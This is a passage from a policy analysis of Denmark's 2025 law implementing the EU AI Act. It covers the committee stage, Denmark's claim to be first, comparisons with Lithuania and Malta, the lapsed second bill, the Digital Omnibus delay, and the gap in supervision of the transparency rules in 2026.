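Stage Olsen proposed the only two amendments on 23 April, the deadline. *Ændringsforslag til lovforslag nr. L 154* (Stage, 2025) describes both as clarifications of language.

The first changed section 6(4), under which the police help the authorities carry out inspections. It replaced *kontrollens* ("of the control") with *kontrolbesøgets* ("of the inspection visit"), the term used earlier in the same section. This makes it slightly clearer that the police help with the visit itself and not with supervision in general, although the section was already about inspection visits.

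The second amendment inserted the word *for* into section 9(1), on the Agency's rules for certifying organisations. This makes clear that the phrase about suspending or withdrawing an organisation's approval belongs to the list of procedures the Agency may regulate. Neither amendment changed anyone's rights or duties in substance.

The committee endorsed both and recommended the bill for adoption. Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig* (2025) records two meetings on the bill and no minority. The parties represented on the committee held 170 of the 179 seats in the Folketing, so the bill was almost certain to pass on 8 May. A year earlier, SF, the Red-Green Alliance and the Alternative had wanted Datatilsynet to be the supervisor, but they now joined in recommending a law that gave most of the work to the Agency.

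Danish committee reports often include political remarks, in which parties explain their position or record a reservation. The secretariat left blank spaces for party names and comments in the draft report, Folketinget's *1. udkast til Betænkning over Forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser til* (2025). Nobody filled them in, and the final report has no section for political remarks.

### How much was there to decide?

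The bill may have passed quietly because the AI Act had left the Folketing little to decide. The EU had already settled the bans, the maximum fines and the deadline for naming authorities, and rejecting the bill would have put Denmark in breach of EU law. This is a good explanation for why every party on the committee supported having such an act.

It does not explain why they accepted this one unchanged. In her answers, Stage Olsen identified two matters that the EU had left open: whether inspections need a court order, and how companies can appeal. It had left others open too. Article 99 of the AI Act, for example, lets each state decide how far its public authorities can be fined, and L 154 left most of them exempt. The ministry had also deleted the draft's ban on government instructions to the supervisors. None of the five written questions was about either point, though both concern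 how the law works when the state itself is suspected of breaking it.

The distribution of seats in parliament partly explains the restraint. A Conservative amendment requiring court orders would have needed votes from almost the whole opposition, and would probably have failed. But a party can write a reservation into a committee report with little effort and without winning a vote. Raabjerg had read the objections and received answers she could have challenged, yet her party recorded no reservation about inspections, appeals or money.

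The Folketing appears to have left real choices to the ministry, with one large exception. The parties decided for themselves who should supervise AI in May 2024, when nine of them rejected SF's alternative. They saw the objections about the supervisors' powers but kept the ministry's solution. They may have expected another opportunity, since Olsen had already announced the second bill.

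## Was Denmark first to comply, and what happened next?

Denmark was one of the first EU states to pass a law for enforcing the AI Act, but Lithuania legislated almost four months earlier. By August 2026 Denmark had fallen behind. The AI Act's transparency rules had begun to apply, but no Danish authority was responsible for them, because the second bill had lapsed at a general election.

### Who called Denmark first

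PPC Land, a trade publication for marketers, reported in the summer of 2025 that Denmark was the first member state to adopt national legislation implementing the AI Act. The same article called Denmark the first to "complete national implementation", which is a much larger claim. Earlier legal commentary on the Folketing's vote more cautiously described Denmark as among the first.

PPC Land also wrote that Denmark had positioned itself as a regulatory leader. Stage Olsen did not claim this in her 1 April 2025 answer to Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen's question 4, or in her later letter to the digital committee about the second bill. In that answer, Digitaliseringsministeriet quoted the Agency for Digital Government, which wrote that, as far as it knew, only Malta had made a final choice of market surveillance authorities.

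Being first could mean naming the authorities, passing a law or complying in full. Denmark announced early, in April 2024, that it had chosen the Agency, but the announcement gave the Agency no legal powers. Lithuania and Malta are the states to compare with Denmark.

| | Lithuania | Denmark | Malta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Amendments to two existing laws | Separate act | Two legal notices |
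| Date | Adopted 14 January 2025 | Adopted 8 May 2025 | One notice published 10 October 2025 |
| Effect | Many provisions due in force 1 April 2025 | In force 2 August 2025 | Powers usable from 2 August 2026 |
| Market surveillance | Communications regulator | The Agency, Datatilsynet, the Court Administration and the courts | Digital innovation authority and data protection commissioner |

Lithuania's Ministry of the Economy and Innovation dates the parliament's vote to 14 January 2025. The amendments made the Innovation Agency the notifying authority, and the Communications Regulatory Authority the market surveillance authority and single point of contact. According to the ministry's *Seimas approves amendments to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence in Lithuania* (2025), many of the provisions were to take effect on 1 April, the day Stage Olsen signed her answer about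 Malta.

The Agency may not have known about the Lithuanian vote, or may not have considered Lithuania's choice final. Months later the Lithuanian ministry still described dividing the work between the communications regulator and the existing sectoral authorities as its main challenge. But Malta's choice was no more settled in law. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (Pinto, 2025) found that by July two Maltese bodies had announced their new roles on their own websites, while the government had published no formal designation.

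Malta's legislation came in the autumn. *Legal Notice 226 of 2025* (Government of Malta, 2025) made the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) the country's single point of contact and a market surveillance authority. *Legal Notice 227 of 2025* (Government of Malta, 2025), published on 10 October, covers the data protection commissioner, whose office said in *AI Regulations come into force* (IDPC, 2025) that its task was to monitor certain high-risk systems. The MDIA states that both bodies could use their enforcement powers only from 2 August 2026, so Danish authorities could act against prohibited practices a year before the Maltese ones.

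Denmark has a better claim to the first separate statute. Lithuania put its provisions into existing laws on innovation and information society services, and its ministry's two summaries describe the authorities' tasks but no penalties. Cullen International's *EU AI Act implementation* (2025) surveyed 18 EU countries and found in September that only Denmark and Italy had a national AI law in place. Cullen left out nine member states, but Pinto looked at all 27 and found that only Denmark and Lithuania had legally designated their authorities by the 2 August 2025 deadline. Italy adopted its law after that date. So Denmark was probably the first state to pass a dedicated act that combined authorities, powers and penalties.

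Denmark had its enforcers in place on time, which few other states managed, but no state could have complied in full in 2025 because most of the AI Act did not yet apply. Pinto found that, a week before the deadline, 21 states had not yet sent their parliaments a bill and 13 of the 27 had not announced their authorities. French ministries reportedly could not agree on how to divide the powers. Luxembourg's parliament was still examining a bill it had received months earlier, and an early election had slowed the work in Germany.

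Lithuania's early law was also partial. The government did not approve a fuller law on implementing the AI Act until May 2026, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of the Economy and Innovation's *Lithuania is developing an artificial intelligence system to boost innovation* (2026), and parliament still had to vote on it. The two states that met the 2025 deadline both did so by passing the most urgent part first, and both were still waiting for the rest a year later.

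### Was the Danish choice of supervisor unusual?

Bech-Nielsen had asked whether other countries had also given supervision to a government agency, not who was first. The Agency replied that most planned to use existing authorities, including agencies. It had heard this on 25 March 2025 at a meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the AI Act.

Pinto's study largely confirms the forecast. It compares the plans of 14 states, some of them unofficial drafts. Most relied on existing bodies, though Spain and Poland chose new ones dedicated to AI. The number of market surveillance authorities ranged from one to thirteen. Nine states, including Denmark, gave their data protection authority a role in market surveillance. The other five did not, including Lithuania, Italy and Germany, where the data protection authorities protested that the plan would greatly weaken fundamental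 rights.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had recommended in July 2024 that states have those authorities supervise high-risk AI and serve as the single point of contact. Of the 14 states, only Luxembourg planned to make its data protection authority the single point of contact. Denmark's combination of an ordinary agency and a data protection authority with a smaller role was therefore not unusual. This answers Bech-Nielsen's question but doesn't settle the worry behind it, because a common arrangement can still leave a supervisor too close to its minister.

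### The second bill

The 2025 Act covers only the prohibited practices. It names no supervisors for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. It also does not cover the transparency rules, which require chatbots to tell people they are talking to AI and deepfakes to be labelled.

Stage Olsen sent the digital committee a draft of the second bill on 16 September 2025, six weeks after the 2025 Act took effect. Stage (2025) explained in *Orientering om høring over udkast til lovforslag* that the bill would repeal that Act, carry over its relevant provisions and add rules on high-risk AI and transparency. She wanted a single law for the whole regulation, so that authorities and companies would have one clear text to follow. The new law was to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025),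 the Agency's letter to the bodies it consulted. The 2025 Act, which made Denmark one of the first countries to comply, would then have been in force for exactly a year.

The Agency again ran the consultation, this time with an online meeting for questions. The deadline for comments was 8 October in the minister's letter and 15 October in the Agency's.

KL had not responded to the first draft, but this one affected the municipalities much more. In its response, KL (2025) asked the state to compensate municipalities for the extra work that KL expected from the AI Act. Municipalities would have to train staff, document and monitor high-risk systems, assess their effects on fundamental rights, register them and inform citizens. Much of this work is required by the AI Act rather than the Danish bill. Stage Olsen had used the same distinction to explain why L 154 showed no cost to the state.

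Danske Regioner also brought up the cost and two legal problems. The draft gave authorities a basis for processing ordinary personal data, but the regions were unsure whether it was enough for sensitive data. They also questioned a provision on organisations that wrongly classify a system as not high-risk in order to avoid the rules. They asked what would prove this motive, and what would happen to a public authority that misclassified a system in good faith. These are practical questions for hospitals, which have to classify a system before any supervisor looks at it.

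The government planned to introduce the bill in the second half of February 2026, according to the legislative programme published by Folketinget. It did so, but a general election followed in March, and in Denmark unfinished bills lapse when an election is held.

The election was the immediate cause of the delay, but the timetable had made the bill vulnerable to one. Comments were due by mid-October, and introduction was planned for late February, four months later. The Folketing had taken ten weeks to pass L 154. At that pace, a bill introduced in November could have become law before the election, but one introduced in late February needed a spring session without interruption.

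### Simplifying and delaying the AI Act

While her officials prepared to enforce the AI Act, Stage Olsen argued for changes to it. Denmark held the presidency of the Council of the EU, in which national ministers negotiate EU laws, from July to December 2025. The European Commission was planning a package to simplify the EU's digital rules, later called the Digital Omnibus. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister* that in July, two weeks before the 2025 Act took effect, Stage Olsen wanted the package to cover the AI Act and the Digital Services Act as well.

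The Danish government was mainly concerned about overlapping and unclear rules. In a 2025 position paper, it asked for guidance to help companies find out which provisions apply to them, when they apply and how to comply. It also wanted the GDPR to fit better with the AI Act and the Data Act. On 29 April 2025, nine days before the Folketing passed L 154, it had already given two European commissioners a paper on easing compliance with data protection rules.

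A government can enforce a law on time and ask the EU to improve it without contradicting itself. But the possible changes made it harder for companies and authorities to prepare for August 2026, because they could not know which duties would apply by then.

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI. Its preamble, in the Council of the EU's text, cites delays in drawing up technical standards, which are meant to give providers concrete ways to meet the requirements. This is a strong reason for a delay, because a company that must comply before the standards exist has to guess what compliance means and may have to redo the work. Many states were also late in appointing supervisors, so the high-risk rules would have started without anyone to enforce them in parts of the EU.

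Dansk Industri welcomed the agreement that the European Parliament and the Council reached on 7 May 2026. It argued that unclear and overlapping rules were expensive, especially for smaller firms. It also wanted further simplification for makers of medical devices, who still risked having to follow two sets of requirements.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments*, described a clear split between left and right in the European Parliament that February. Centrist and conservative members wanted to exempt industrial uses of AI altogether, while progressive groups wanted stronger enforcement and sought to undo most of the Commission's proposals. A delay harms people such as job applicants, who must wait longer for protections the EU had already promised them. It also puts companies that prepared for the original date at a disadvantage.

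Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported the reform's formal approval on 10 July, barely three weeks before the high-risk duties were due to start.

### The gap in August 2026

Without the delay, the rules for many high-risk systems would have begun to apply on 2 August 2026 with no Danish law naming their supervisors. But the transparency rules still took effect that day.

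| Rules | Apply from | Supervisor named in Danish law, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | The Agency, Datatilsynet, the Court Administration and the courts |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | None |
| New bans on AI for intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Unclear, as the 2025 Act was written before them |
| High-risk AI in areas such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | None |
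| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | None |

The ministry confirmed that it was still working on appointing supervisors for the transparency rules, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a news agency report published on 6 August. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the parliamentary year starting that autumn.

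Johan Busse, chair of the Data Ethics Council, objected that the rules were not symbolic. He said a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain about it. Other laws may help in some cases, such as data protection law when a deepfake shows an identifiable person, but they do not make anyone responsible for the missing label.

Businesses were dissatisfied too. Andreas Holbak Espersen of Dansk Industri pointed out that companies cannot put off compliance until the next parliamentary year, and said they should be able to expect authorities that can administer new rules and advise on them. His complaint is fair, especially about advice, because freedom from penalties is of limited use to a company that wants to follow the rules but doesn't know whether a particular image requires a label.

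B.T. overstated the problem when it wrote that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. The 2025 Act remained in force, and the Agency and Datatilsynet could still enforce the bans. Denmark lacked a supervisor only for the newer rules. Malta now appeared to be ahead on these, because its authorities could use their powers from the day the transparency rules began to apply.

Denmark may also have exposed itself to legal action by the EU. Pinto notes that the Commission can open an infringement procedure against a state that has not met its duties under the AI Act, starting with a formal letter and, if necessary, going as far as the EU's Court of Justice. Denmark avoided that risk in 2025 by naming its authorities on time, but neither their mandate nor the Danish penalties cover the transparency rules.

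If the new government reintroduces the second bill, it will have to update it. The September 2025 draft assumed that the high-risk rules would start in August 2026, and it predates the EU's two new bans. The bill is the obvious place to specify who enforces the bans and to make breaches clearly punishable.

A different Danish bill, on how public authorities may develop and use AI systems that process personal data, is easy to confuse with this one because the Agency prepared both. The University of Copenhagen's *New bill* (2026) mentioned the public-authorities bill on 24 February, around the time the government planned to introduce the second bill. The Agency put the public-authorities bill out for consultation on 14 September 2026, with comments due by 12 October, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026).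 That consultation does not mean that the second bill has been revived.

### A new ministry

Since the election, responsibility for the 2025 Act has moved from Stage Olsen's Ministry of Digital Affairs to the Ministry of Research, Education and Digitalisation, under which Folketinget listed it by July 2026. Its minister is therefore now responsible for the Act, including the powers to make further rules under it, and for reintroducing the second bill. In August, the ministry answered questions about the missing supervisor.

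### The first checks on prohibited practices

The Agency continued working on the bans while waiting for the second bill. In September 2026, it announced in Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first supervisory checks, which covered the telemarketing industry, among others. The headline and summary mention no breach or penalty.

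Telemarketing is a sensible place to start because a company that sells by telephone could break two of the bans the Agency enforces. It could use software that infers its employees' moods, or AI that manipulates customers into harmful purchases.

The announcement came thirteen months after the Agency received its powers and nineteen months after the bans began to apply. The trade union confederation FH had asked for quick checks in the first consultation.
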